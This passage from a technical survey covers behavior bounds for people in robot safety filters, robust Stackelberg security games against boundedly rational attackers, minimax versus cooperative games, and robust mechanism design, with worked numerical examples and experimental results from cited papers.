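After half a second, the filter drops running from the bound. At 0.75 seconds, it calculates that another step at full speed will leave a gap of at least one meter. The robot needs 0.875 meters if people only walk, so the filter allows the step, but the person runs.

The estimate recovers at the next check, but the robot now needs a gap of 1.375 meters and has only 0.75, so it brakes fully. If the person keeps running, they collide 0.24 seconds later, with the robot still moving at about 0.8 meters a second. A filter that had kept the limit of 2 meters a second would have started braking at a gap of two meters and avoided contact.

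A robot that noticed the run immediately, at a gap of 1.625 meters, could still have stopped. But if the person had stood still for one more check, the robot would have been 1.25 meters away at full speed and could not have stopped in time even with an instant update. In general, if a state is safe under the narrow bound but not under the wide one, a person who uses the whole wide bound can force contact from that state, however quickly the robot learns. Narrowing the bound makes a safety filter more efficient by letting the robot into those states.

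Long periods of normal behavior also slow the recovery. If the person had stood still for ten checks instead of three, the odds in favor of the model would have been about 20,000 to 1, and the robot would have needed three checks of running to restore the wider limit.

### Widening the bound when the model fits badly

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) uses a parameter of its human model, $\beta$, to measure how far to trust the model. The model, a common one for approximately rational people, makes an action's probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the person's reward for the action. With a large $\beta$ the person almost always picks the best action, and with $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely. The robot estimates $\beta$ as it watches the person. If the person takes actions that have low probability under the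 model, the estimate falls and the predictions spread out.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, apply this to two cars. Their model treats a human driver as either a leader, who expects the robot car to make room, or a follower, who responds to the robot car's plan. The robot updates its joint belief $b$ about the role $r$ and the rationality $\beta$ from the driver's recent controls $\hat{u}_H$ and its own, $\hat{u}_R$:

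$$b'(r,\beta) \;\propto\; P(\hat{u}_H \mid \hat{u}_R;\, r, \beta)\; b(r,\beta)$$

It then drops any future trajectory with a probability of 0.001 or less. The largest and smallest controls in the remaining trajectories become the limits for a backward reachable set, which the robot looks up in a precomputed bank. If the driver's behavior fits neither role, the belief shifts to the lowest $\beta$, nearly every trajectory remains, and the limits return to the full physical range.

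In simulated roundabout merges, the robot avoided collisions whether it used the full worst-case set or the adjusted one. When the driver behaved as the model predicted, the adjusted set cut the override rate, which measures how often the safety controller took over from the planner, from 23.3 to 4.7 and raised the robot's reward by about 28%. With a distracted driver who held the controls constant, the rate fell only from 42.1 to 41.7, so the robot had correctly stopped relying on the model. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate, the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs.

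This is the clearest evidence that a robot can use a model of people without assuming the model is correct. It is limited evidence of safety, though, because each test had only 20 runs, and a method that crashes in one run out of ten has about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a crash. The distracted driver was also easy to detect because the model fit that driver's behavior poorly. A driver who yields until the limits have narrowed and then accelerates would be much harder to detect, for the reason the worked example shows.

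Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. Drivers entered the adjusted unsafe set less often than the full one, but still entered it. Even a set based on the controls each driver was about to use, which no real robot could know, was more cautious than the drivers. Better predictions therefore won't remove all of the excess caution, because some of it comes from the worst-case calculation itself.

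Neural networks can predict traffic in more detail than such a game, but they may fail in situations that are rare in their training data. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, use a network called Trajectron++, which predicts a driver's steering and acceleration as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They widen it to

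$$u \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu, \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Sigma\right), \qquad 0.03 \le \beta \le 1$$

and update $\beta$ by Bayes' rule after each observed action. To keep the belief from becoming too certain, they mix a little of the initial 50–50 belief back in at every step. In the worked example, a mix of 2% would keep the belief in the model at or below 99%, so one check of running would always restore the wider limit.

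They tested two situations in which the network predicted badly, with the robot car traveling at 21 meters a second. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the far right lane. When the robot car did not rely fully on the network, it detected the danger 52 meters before the stop line and stopped comfortably. When it did, it detected the danger at 10 meters and crashed, because stopping from that speed takes 22 meters even at maximum braking. In the other situation, a driver ran a stop sign. The robot car detected the danger at 48 meters, but with full reliance on the network it detected the danger at 6 meters and crashed again.

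Both results show the value of noticing bad predictions early, but Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest $\beta$ by hand on these same two cases and did not compare the method with the full worst case. The bound is also narrow, because for each control they keep only the central 7.5% of the distribution. At the lowest confidence the spread is 5.8 times larger, yet the range still covers only about 41% of the probability in the network's original prediction for that control. The region the car avoids is larger than this suggests, because the driver may hold an extreme control for the full three seconds, but it still leaves out much of what a driver could do.

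### Learning one driver's range on the road

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, do without a model of what drivers want. Their car records the accelerations of each nearby vehicle and assumes that future accelerations $u$ will stay within an ellipse around the recorded ones:

$$\hat{U} = \{\, u : (u-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (u-\mu) \le 1 \,\}$$

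Here $\mu$ is the center of the ellipse and $\Sigma$ sets its shape. When a driver's acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the car replaces the ellipse with the smallest one it can find that contains both the old ellipse and the new acceleration, so the bound can widen but never narrow. In the tests, the bound started deliberately small, at 0.2 meters per second squared lengthwise and 0.1 sideways.

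The car uses this bound to plan a backup path that avoids everywhere the other vehicles could go. It also plans a faster path that avoids only their predicted positions. The two paths share their first 0.4 seconds, so the car can start on the faster one and still switch to the backup.

In the main test, a simulated car met a recorded highway driver who changed lanes, paused and then abruptly cut in. Each planner made 33 runs.

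| Planner | Collisions | Average speed | Smallest distance to another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positions only | 27% | 19.9 m/s | 0.3 m |
| Fixed worst case | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 6.5 m |
| Learned range | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 1.5 m |

With the learned range, the planner recovered most of the speed it lost when planning for the worst case, and it had no collisions. Part of that gain came from the backup path, since an earlier planner that used the same learned ranges without a backup path averaged only 14.3 meters a second. The "worst case" was also mild, at 3 meters per second squared, since most cars can brake more than twice that hard on a dry road.

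Yang and colleagues prove that the car stays safe for every acceleration in the ellipse, but the proof for normal driving assumes that the ellipse stays the same for longer than the planning horizon, which was four seconds in the tests. The guarantee therefore holds while other drivers do nothing new. A driver's first sudden swerve falls outside the ellipse, and the car then depends on having enough room left to respond. This is most likely early in an encounter, because the ellipse starts small and the car has seen little of the driver. Starting with the worst-case accelerations would restore the guarantee, but this ellipse never shrinks, so the car would drive like the slower planner throughout.

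### Setting a margin from past errors

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets a margin from past prediction errors without assuming a particular distribution for them. Suppose a robot has recorded 99 errors in predicting where people will be, and uses the 95th smallest as its margin. If the next error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100, it has a 5% chance of exceeding the margin.

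The calculation holds only if the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This requires new encounters to resemble the old ones. If an engineer calibrates the robot on office workers in a lobby and then sends it past a school as classes end, the new errors will tend to rank among the largest. The 5% figure no longer applies, and the robot may not detect the change until the errors appear. Errors at successive moments of one encounter aren't exchangeable either, because each position depends on the one before.

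Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, adapt the idea to a control barrier function, the limit on a robot's approach to the edge of its safe set. They compare the barrier condition under predicted human movement with its value under actual movement. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th past error, the loss from using a margin $\lambda$ is the amount by which the error exceeds it. The method picks the smallest margin that keeps the weighted average loss below a target $\alpha$:

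$$\hat{\lambda} = \min\Big\{ \lambda : \frac{\sum_i w_i \max(0, |e_i| - \lambda) + M}{1 + \sum_i w_i} \le \alpha \Big\}$$

The weights $w_i$ favor recent data, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The expected loss is then at most $\alpha + \eta$, where $\eta$ measures how far the data depart from exchangeability. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that $\eta$ is hard to compute but expect it to be small when behavior changes gradually.

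A limit on the average loss is weaker than a limit on the chance of a large error. Adding an extra margin of $(\alpha+\eta)/\gamma$ gives the stronger limit, keeping the chance of exceeding the total margin at or below $\gamma$ at each time step. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.01, so a 99% guarantee needs an extra margin of at least 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1. The online algorithm, as written, uses only $\hat{\lambda}$, which a neural network estimates from the current situation, without the extra margin.

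The simulations included 100 head-on meetings with one person and 500 runs through a crowd, whose movements came from a model trained on real pedestrians. They did not include a full worst-case controller, and the nearest comparison is a fixed margin.

| Controller | Collisions, one person | Goal reached, one person | Collisions, crowd | Goal reached, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
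| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin gave by far the most useful robot, and in the crowd it was also the safest, perhaps because a robot that holds back too much still gets in people's way. But it missed the intended 99% safety rate, with violations in 15% of trials with one person and 53% in the crowd. Gonzales and colleagues attribute this to errors in the neural network and warn that the method will perform worse if behavior changes after calibration. The pedestrian recordings also contain no robots, so the calibration could be wrong from the start if people move differently around one.

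Even a true 99% guarantee at each step would be weak over a whole encounter. The head-on meetings lasted 80 steps. If the errors were independent, the chance of staying within the margin for all 80 would be about 45%, and without assuming independence, the guaranteed chance is only 20%. Gonzales and colleagues contrast their method with one that adjusts the margin during operation but limits only the *average* violation over time. A robot could meet that limit over a year even if most of its errors happened where they are most dangerous, such as outside a school.

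## Allowing for limited rationality in strategic choices

People's goals can also narrow a behavior bound. A burglar could break into an empty shed, but the police have good reason to worry more about the jewelry shop next door. Nobody chooses perfectly, though, so a proof that covers only the burglar's best option no longer applies if the burglar makes a mistake. A *bounded-rationality envelope* is a behavior bound that contains every choice that is at most a stated amount worse than the best response. To use one, an engineer has to know roughly what people want and how bad their choices can be.

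### One guard and two sites

In a Stackelberg game, one side (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. The leader can commit to a fixed action or to probabilities over several actions. For example, someone who watches an airport with randomly assigned patrols for weeks can learn how often each terminal has a patrol, but not where today's patrol will be.

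Suppose a defender has one guard, who is at site A with probability $c$ and otherwise at site B. The attacker chooses one site.

| Site attacked | Attacker's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10(1-c)$ | $4(1-c)$ |
| B | $5c$ | $12c$ |

The attacker's best response is to attack the site with the larger gain, which is A as long as $c$ is below 2/3. In that range, the defender's loss falls as $c$ rises, so the defender raises $c$ to 2/3. The attacker then gains 3.33 at either site. The defender loses 1.33 if the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor and attacks A, but 8 if the attacker picks B.

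A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's goals would use the full worst case and minimize the larger of the two losses. This gives $c = 1/4$, where the defender loses 3 whichever site the attacker chooses.

The envelope gives answers in between. Let $u_j(c)$ be the attacker's gain at site $j$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the defender allows for:

$$E_\varepsilon(c) = \{\, j : u_j(c) \ge \max_k u_k(c) - \varepsilon \,\}$$

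To keep B out of this set when $\varepsilon = 1$, the defender has to make A better than B for the attacker by more than 1. This requires $10(1-c) - 5c > 1$, so the defender sets $c$ just under 0.6, and the loss is about 1.6. For other values of $\varepsilon$ up to 6.25, $c$ is just under $(10-\varepsilon)/15$ and the loss is about $(20+4\varepsilon)/15$.

| Errors the defender allows for | Chance of guarding A | Loss if A is attacked | Loss if B is attacked |
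|---|---|---|---|
| None, and ties favor the defender | 0.67 | 1.33 | 8 |
| Up to 1 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Up to 3 | 0.47 | 2.13 | 5.6 |
| More than 6.25 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 |

Each extra point of error the defender allows for lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.27, until the answer equals the full worst case. The last column shows what happens if the envelope is too narrow. A defender who allows for errors up to 1 loses 7.2 if the attacker makes a slightly larger one.

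An apparent error by the attacker may instead reflect the defender's misjudgment of the attacker's payoffs. For example, an attacker who gains $9c$ at B, rather than the $5c$ the defender assumed, would attack B on purpose when $c$ is just under 0.6. The envelope is therefore sound only if $\varepsilon$ covers both the attacker's mistakes and the defender's misjudgment.

### What a small allowance costs

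*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) develops the general theory. The paper leaves errors of exactly $\varepsilon$ out of the set, so the defender in the example can choose 0.6 instead of a number just below it. Gan, Han and colleagues prove that, with this change, a best commitment always exists. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the leader's guaranteed payoff never rises, and it stays between the payoff against a perfect follower and the full worst case.

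They also prove that a small allowance lowers the leader's payoff by a limited amount. Let $\Delta$ be the largest margin by which the leader can make any response it chooses better for the follower than all others. If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is less than $\Delta$, the leader's payoff is at most $\varepsilon/\Delta$ lower than it would be against a perfectly rational follower.

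Mixing two strategies, as in the proof, also solves the example. Site A has no advantage for the attacker at $c = 2/3$ and an advantage of 10 at $c = 0$, when the guard is never there. To create an advantage of 1, the defender gives the $c = 0$ strategy a weight of one tenth, which makes $c = 0.9 \times 2/3 = 0.6$.

Finding the best commitment is harder when the follower has many options. The method in the existence proof may have to check every possible set of near-best responses, and the number of sets doubles with each added option. Gan and colleagues show that even approximating the best commitment closely is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect a fast method that works for every game. In one game they construct, the two simpler alternatives, the strategy for a perfect follower and the full worst-case strategy, both fall short of the best robust strategy by at least a quarter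 of the payoff range.

The danger at $c = 2/3$ is typical of Stackelberg games. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) consider games in which both sides' payoffs are drawn at random from continuous distributions. They prove that, with probability one, the best commitment against a perfect follower is either a fixed action with a single best response or a randomized strategy that leaves the follower an equally good response that is worse for the leader. This result matters for security schedules, which are usually randomized.

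The defender can avoid the exact tie while giving up almost no payoff, but the danger remains. At $c = 0.66$, the attacker strictly prefers A by only 0.1. If the attacker overlooks that difference and picks B, the defender loses 7.92.

Other work extends this reasoning to more complicated games. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) studies games in which several followers may settle into any of several equilibria, and the leader plans for the worst one. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* covers games with a sequence of moves, including games against opponents who can look only a few moves ahead.

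### Making large mistakes less likely

An envelope treats every choice inside it as possible and everything outside it as impossible. *Quantal response* is a model in which people choose better options more often, but sometimes choose worse ones. The usual formula gives option $j$ the probability

$$q_j = \frac{e^{\lambda u_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda u_k}}$$

This has the same form as the model robots use to predict how approximately rational people walk, and a larger $\lambda$ again means fewer mistakes. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, developed a way to compute a defender's strategy against such an attacker.

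With $\lambda = 0.76$, an estimate from the group's earlier experiments, the defender in the example does best at $c = 0.45$. The attacker then picks B about 8% of the time, and the defender's expected loss is 2.45. But if $\lambda$ is actually 0.3, the attacker picks B 27% of the time and the expected loss rises to 3.08, slightly more than the full worst case. A defender who knows only that $\lambda$ is at least 0.3 can plan for the worst value in that range by choosing $c = 0.34$, which keeps the expected loss to at most 2.91.

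In *Monotonic Maximin*, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues avoid estimating $\lambda$. They assume only that the attacker never chooses a worse option more often than a better one, and plan for the worst set of choice probabilities that satisfies this rule. The resulting guarantee covers every quantal response model with a few reasonable properties.

This assumption is too weak to help in the two-site example, where the answer is again $c = 1/4$ and a loss of 3. It does help in a three-target example from Jiang and colleagues, in which higher payoffs are better for the defender. Planning for the full worst case guarantees −4.38, while their method guarantees −3.65. The strategy designed for a perfect attacker yields about 3.5 against such an attacker but could yield −3.8 under the same assumption.

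However, the −3.65 depends on targets 2 and 3 being equally attractive to the attacker, because the rule then requires the attacker to choose them equally often. If the attacker values target 3 slightly more than the defender thinks and always attacks it, the defender's payoff is about −8.8. Jiang and colleagues tested small random errors in the payoffs of simulated attackers and found that their method kept its lead on average, but the lead disappeared as the errors grew.

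A third approach limits the defender's extra loss in proportion to the size of the attacker's mistake. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, presents MATCH, a method in which the defender loses at most $\beta$ extra points for each point the attacker gives up by choosing badly. With $\beta = 1$, the two-site example again gives $c = 0.45$. An attacker who picks B gives up 3.2 points, and the defender loses 3.2 points more than if the attacker had picked A. MATCH has no sudden cutoff at $\varepsilon$, but the defender can still lose 5.4 points.

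### Experiments with paid attackers

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested COBRA, a method that allows for near-best responses and for people's tendency to assume that guards are spread evenly. They had 218 people play 2,960 games in which three pirates guarded eight doors, modeled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. In the main experiments, engineering students started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. They either saw the guard positions from 0, 5 or 20 previous rounds or were told the exact probabilities.

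Pita and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 2.5 points, which put three or four of the eight doors in the envelope. The table shows one set of payoffs, for players who knew the probabilities, and uses the version of COBRA that does not adjust for how people perceive probabilities.

| What the defender planned for | Payoff promised to the defender | Choices that gave the defender at least that much |
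|---|---|---|
| A perfect attacker | 0.39 | 12.5% |
| Errors up to 2.5 points | −0.36 | 70% |
| Any choice | −1.63 | 100% |

The envelope described these players much better than perfect rationality did, but in 30% of choices the defender still received less than the guaranteed payoff. The worst door gave an expected payoff of −4.58. The researchers chose $\varepsilon$ partly to make the three strategies differ, so a larger value might have worked better as a bound, though it would also have moved the strategy closer to the full worst case.

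COBRA did well on average. With these payoffs and known probabilities, a version with a fixed adjustment for perception averaged −0.33, compared with −2.19 for the strategy designed for a perfect attacker. But with another set of payoffs, where attackers' mistakes did less damage, the strategy designed for a perfect attacker did better until the researchers tried a new setting for COBRA.

Yang and colleagues then reported that quantal response gave better results than COBRA. This led to experiments comparing quantal response, which models people's errors, with MATCH, which limits the damage from them. In these experiments, 363 online workers played 8,823 games across 104 sets of payoffs. They received $1.50 plus a bonus based on their scores. MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in 42 of 100 newly generated sets and significantly worse in 6. The quantal response model failed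 a statistical test of fit in 83 of the 100.

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) improved the model by replacing the attacker's expected gain with a weighted sum of three numbers that players saw on the screen: the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty. The new model passed the test of fit in 51% of the same 100 sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response with one fixed $\lambda$. In all, 547 people played 11,102 games.

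| Players | Sets of payoffs | New model better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 22 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Security experts, 8 targets | 22 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, original weights | 22 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 22 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The 27 experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They chose more rationally than the online workers, but far from perfectly, and the strategy that assumed a perfectly rational attacker did worse than the new model in all 22 sets. The new model's advantage over MATCH was smaller against the experts. Its weights were fitted to the online workers' choices, and the researchers had too little access to experts to test weights fitted to the experts' choices. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same model of what attackers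 value and tuned its $\beta$, the difference was small, at five wins to three.

These contests measured the defender's average payoff, which favors accurate forecasts. They show that a defender with good data on attackers should use it, but they provide much less evidence about the worst attacker. The researchers also set the players' goals through payments. A real attacker may want publicity, or may accept a smaller gain to do more harm, and no laboratory estimate of $\varepsilon$ or $\lambda$ accounts for such goals.

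### Patrols at airports and ports

Los Angeles International Airport has used a Stackelberg program called ARMOR to schedule security staff since August 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service adopted a similar one in October 2009, according to Pita and colleagues. Bulinski and colleagues list further systems for Coast Guard patrols, fare inspection on public transit and wildlife protection. The early airport and air marshal systems assumed that attackers were perfectly rational. In the COBRA experiments, the airport's method sometimes did worse than planning for the full worst case, and Pita and colleagues then suggested that security at the airport could be improved.

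Years of use show that agencies can work with randomized schedules, but this doesn't validate the assumptions about attackers. Terrorist attacks are so rare that an airport could go years without one even with a bad schedule. Nguyen and colleagues point to fare evasion and forest protection as areas that could supply much more data. An agency could use that data to check how often people's choices fall outside the envelope. An agency that also writes the rules, such as those for paying fares, can reduce mistakes by making good choices easy to recognize.

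### Why minimax works in poker and fails in the kitchen

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent's mistake can never hurt a player who uses a minimax strategy. Let $x^*$ be that strategy, $v$ its guaranteed payoff, and $u(x^*,y)$ the payoff when the opponent does $y$. Then

$$u(x^*,y) \ge v \quad \text{for every } y$$

If the defender in the two-site example lost exactly what the attacker gained, the defender would lose 3.33 at either site when $c = 2/3$, so the tie would be harmless. Pita and colleagues prove that without the adjustment for perception, COBRA gives the minimax strategy in any zero-sum game, for any $\varepsilon$. Balachander finds that in games played on a weighted graph, the leader's strategies are robust to slightly bad responses if the game is zero-sum, but optimal strategies can be fragile if it isn't.

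Two-player poker is zero-sum if the house takes no cut. When the players alternate seats, $v$ is zero, so an exact minimax strategy would at least break even on average against anyone. In January 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em. It approximated a minimax strategy and had no model of how the professionals played. Overnight, it refined parts of its strategy that their bets had shown to be too coarse. The guarantee doesn't hold in poker with more than two players, although a later program, Pluribus, also beat professionals at six-player tables.

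Cooperative games are different because the players share a goal. In Overcooked, two cooks earn points for every soup they deliver. In a layout where one cook can block the other, the worst possible partner prevents every delivery. The best score a cook can guarantee is therefore zero, and every strategy achieves it. The minimax guarantee is still true but vacuous, since it gives a cook no reason to help rather than stand still.

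Partners also need to agree on how to work together. Two people meeting in a corridor can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but not if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found this problem in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. Programs trained with copies of themselves did well together but much worse with people, while those trained with a model learned from human play did better with people. Strouse and colleagues (2021) later got good results without human data by training a program with many different artificial partners. A program can therefore learn to cooperate with strangers without such data, but it still needs experience with a realistic range of partners.

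Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, mixes the two kinds of game. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program from scratch, and it was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game without negotiation, it played in a way that was incompatible with programs trained on human games. Meta's Cicero (2022), which negotiated in English, learned from human games and messages. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents in an online league.

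Safety calculations can use the poker guarantee because engineers can set them up as zero-sum games. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this by assuming that the person's only aim is to reduce the robot's safety margin. Real people usually want the robot to avoid them, but if they act differently from this assumption and stay within the behavior bound, the margin can only be the same or larger. Useful work with people is closer to the cooperative game Overcooked. A robot that hands tools to a mechanic can rely on a worst-case bound to avoid hitting the mechanic's hands, but it must predict which tool the mechanic will need next.

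## Designing rules that work whatever people believe

The defender with one guard had to take the attacker's payoffs as given. An auctioneer or an employer can change people's payoffs, making some actions so unattractive that the behavior bound can exclude them. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people, each with private information, produce an acceptable outcome.

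Classical mechanism design assumes that the designer knows each person's beliefs about the others as exact probabilities. Robust mechanism design weakens or drops that assumption.

### An auction tuned to the bidders' beliefs

A seller has one painting and two possible buyers. Each buyer values it at 10 or 100 and knows only their own value. Both values are 100 with probability 1/3, both are 10 with probability 1/3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 1/6. At best, the seller could sell at the higher of the two values every time, which would bring in 100 with probability 2/3 and 10 otherwise, or 70 on average.

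The seller can't just ask the buyers for their values, because they would understate them. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, describes a solution usually credited to Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean. Each buyer reports a value. The buyer who reports the higher value buys at that price, and a coin toss settles ties. To take part, each buyer must also accept a side bet with the seller. In this example, the buyer receives 20 if the two reports match and pays 40 if they differ.

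A buyer of either type has a 2/3 chance of facing someone with the same value. An honest buyer therefore breaks even on the bet, since 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 40 = 0, and also breaks even on the painting. A high-value buyer who reports 10 has a 1/3 chance of matching, which brings 20 plus an even chance of a painting at 90 below its value. Otherwise the buyer pays 40. The average result is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(20 + 45) - \tfrac{2}{3}(40) = -5$$

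so honesty is better, and the seller earns the full 70.

The scheme works only if buyers hold almost exactly the beliefs the seller assumed. A buyer who puts the chance of a match at 60% expects to lose 4 and stays away. The seller could pay each buyer 2 to take part, but would then earn only 66. Even then, with these stakes, the scheme fails if a buyer puts that chance below about 64%. A high-value buyer who finds out that the other buyer's value is low loses 40 by being honest and gains 65 on average by lying.

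A posted price of 99 earns 66 on average, 4 less than the tuned scheme, but it works whatever the buyers believe about each other. Anyone who values the painting at 100 will accept, and the chance that at least one buyer does is 2/3. The 66 still depends on the seller's statistics about values. A seller who knows only that the painting is worth at least 10 to both buyers can be sure of a sale at 9.

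### Dominant strategies and ex post incentives

Accepting the posted price is a *dominant strategy* for a high-value buyer, meaning that it is at least as good as any alternative whatever the others do. Write $\theta_i$ for what person $i$ knows, $m$ for reports, $g$ for the rule that turns reports into an outcome, and $u_i$ for the person's payoff. Honest reporting is dominant if

$$u_i\big(g(\theta_i, m_{-i}), \theta_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(g(m_i, m_{-i}), \theta_i\big) \quad \text{for all } \theta_i, m_i, m_{-i}$$

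where $m_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's reports. The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analyzed in 1961. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bid therefore affects whether the bidder wins but not the price the winner pays, so there is nothing to gain from shading it. With a minimum price of 99, this auction earns slightly more than the posted price in the example, 66.3, because two high-value buyers bid each other up to 100.

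Dominance is often unattainable when one person's information affects another's payoff. Suppose two companies bid for an oil field after each has run its own test. To each company, the field is worth its own test result plus half the other's. The company that reports the higher result wins and pays 1.5 times the other's reported result. With honest reports of 6 and 4, the first company gets a field worth 8 for a price of 6. As long as the other company reports honestly, a company that wins gains its own result minus the other's, which is positive exactly when an honest report would win. But if the second company reports 5.8 instead of 4, the price rises to 8.7 and the first company loses 0.7 by reporting honestly.

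Honest reporting in this auction is *ex post incentive compatible*. It is each company's best choice even after learning everything the other knows, provided the other is honest:

$$u_i\big(g(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i, \theta_{-i}\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(g(m_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i, \theta_{-i}\big)$$

The table compares the two conditions with the weaker one that the side bets satisfy.

| Condition | When honesty has to be best |
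|---|---|
| Bayesian | On average, under the beliefs the designer assumed |
| Ex post | Whatever the others know, if they report honestly |
| Dominant | Whatever the others know and whatever they report |

In *Robust mechanism design* (2005), Bergemann and Morris asked when a goal that a designer can achieve for every possible set of beliefs must also be achievable ex post, meaning with rules that make honesty best in every case. The converse is easy, because if honesty is best in every case, it is also best on average under any beliefs. For the harder direction, suppose someone is certain of what the others know. Rules that work for all beliefs must work for this person, so honesty must be best in that case, and the same argument covers every other case.

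The argument holds when the designer wants one specific outcome in each case. If several outcomes are acceptable, the designer may be able to choose different ones for people with different beliefs. Bergemann and Morris show that the equivalence can then fail, as it does in some problems where the participants' payments have to balance.

An auction that ignores bidders' beliefs can earn the seller as much in the worst case as one that responds to them. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, describe a 2007 result by Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely on private-value auctions. For certain well-behaved distributions of values, there are beliefs under which no auction earns more than the best dominant-strategy one. For other distributions, rules that respond to beliefs can guarantee the seller more revenue.

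### What a share of the output guarantees

An employer may not even know what a worker can do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who hires an agent, sees only the output, and knows only some of the agent's possible actions. The agent may have others, which the principal cannot list or assign probabilities to. The behavior bound includes every action whose cost to the agent is zero or more.

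Suppose the principal pays the agent half of the output, and one known action produces 100 on average and costs the agent 25 in effort. That action leaves the agent with 50 − 25 = 25, so the agent will choose a different one only if it leaves the agent with at least 25 after effort. Effort never has a negative cost, so the agent's pay must average at least 25 under whatever action the agent picks. The principal keeps the other half of the output, so the principal also always gets at least 25 on average.

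For a share $\alpha$, a known average output $y$ and a known cost $c$, the principal receives $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ for every unit the agent receives. The guarantee is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\alpha y - c)$$

which is largest at $\alpha = \sqrt{c/y}$, where it equals $(\sqrt{y} - \sqrt{c})^2$. With these numbers, the best share is one half and the guarantee is $(10-5)^2 = 25$.

| Agent's share | Principal's average if the agent takes the known action | Guaranteed average |
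|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 23.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 16.7 |

If the principal knew that no other action existed, a quarter share would just cover the agent's effort and leave the principal 75. But suppose the agent finds an effortless way to produce 1. A quarter of that is more than the zero the agent nets from working, so the agent switches and the principal gets 0.75. With a half share, the agent ignores this option. The worst case is then an effortless action that produces 50, which the agent likes as much as the known one.

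Carroll proves that no other contract beats the best linear one, as long as pay depends only on output and is never negative. A bonus contract shows why linearity helps. Suppose the known action produces 50 or 150 with equal chances, and the principal pays 100 for an output of 150 and nothing otherwise. The agent again expects 25 after subtracting the cost of effort. But the agent would do just as well with an effortless action that produces 150 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, which would leave the principal only 12.5 on average.

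The principal can do better by drawing the share at random. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) derive the best such lottery in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. In the example, the lottery draws shares between zero and about 62% and raises the guarantee from 25 to about 38. As with the coin toss in the corridor, this helps only if the other side's options are fixed before the draw. If the agent can look for new shortcuts after seeing the share, the guarantee falls back to 25.

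The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the agent cannot be made to pay the principal. An agent with enough money could buy the whole output in advance for 75, and the principal would then have 75 whatever happened next. The second is that no action benefits the agent privately. If some hidden action could give the agent a private benefit of 11, the best share would rise to 60% and the guarantee would fall to 16. If an agent could steal goods worth 75 or more, no contract would guarantee anything.

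### Limiting the harm from selfish choices

Some designers can't choose the payments. A road planner, for example, usually has to let drivers pick their own routes. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest total cost a central planner could achieve. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced this ratio in 1999.

Suppose commuters can take a highway, which always takes 60 minutes, or a short road, which takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters using it. The short road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the trip lasts 60 minutes. If half of them took the highway, the average would be 45 minutes. The ratio of these two times, 4/3, is the price of anarchy.

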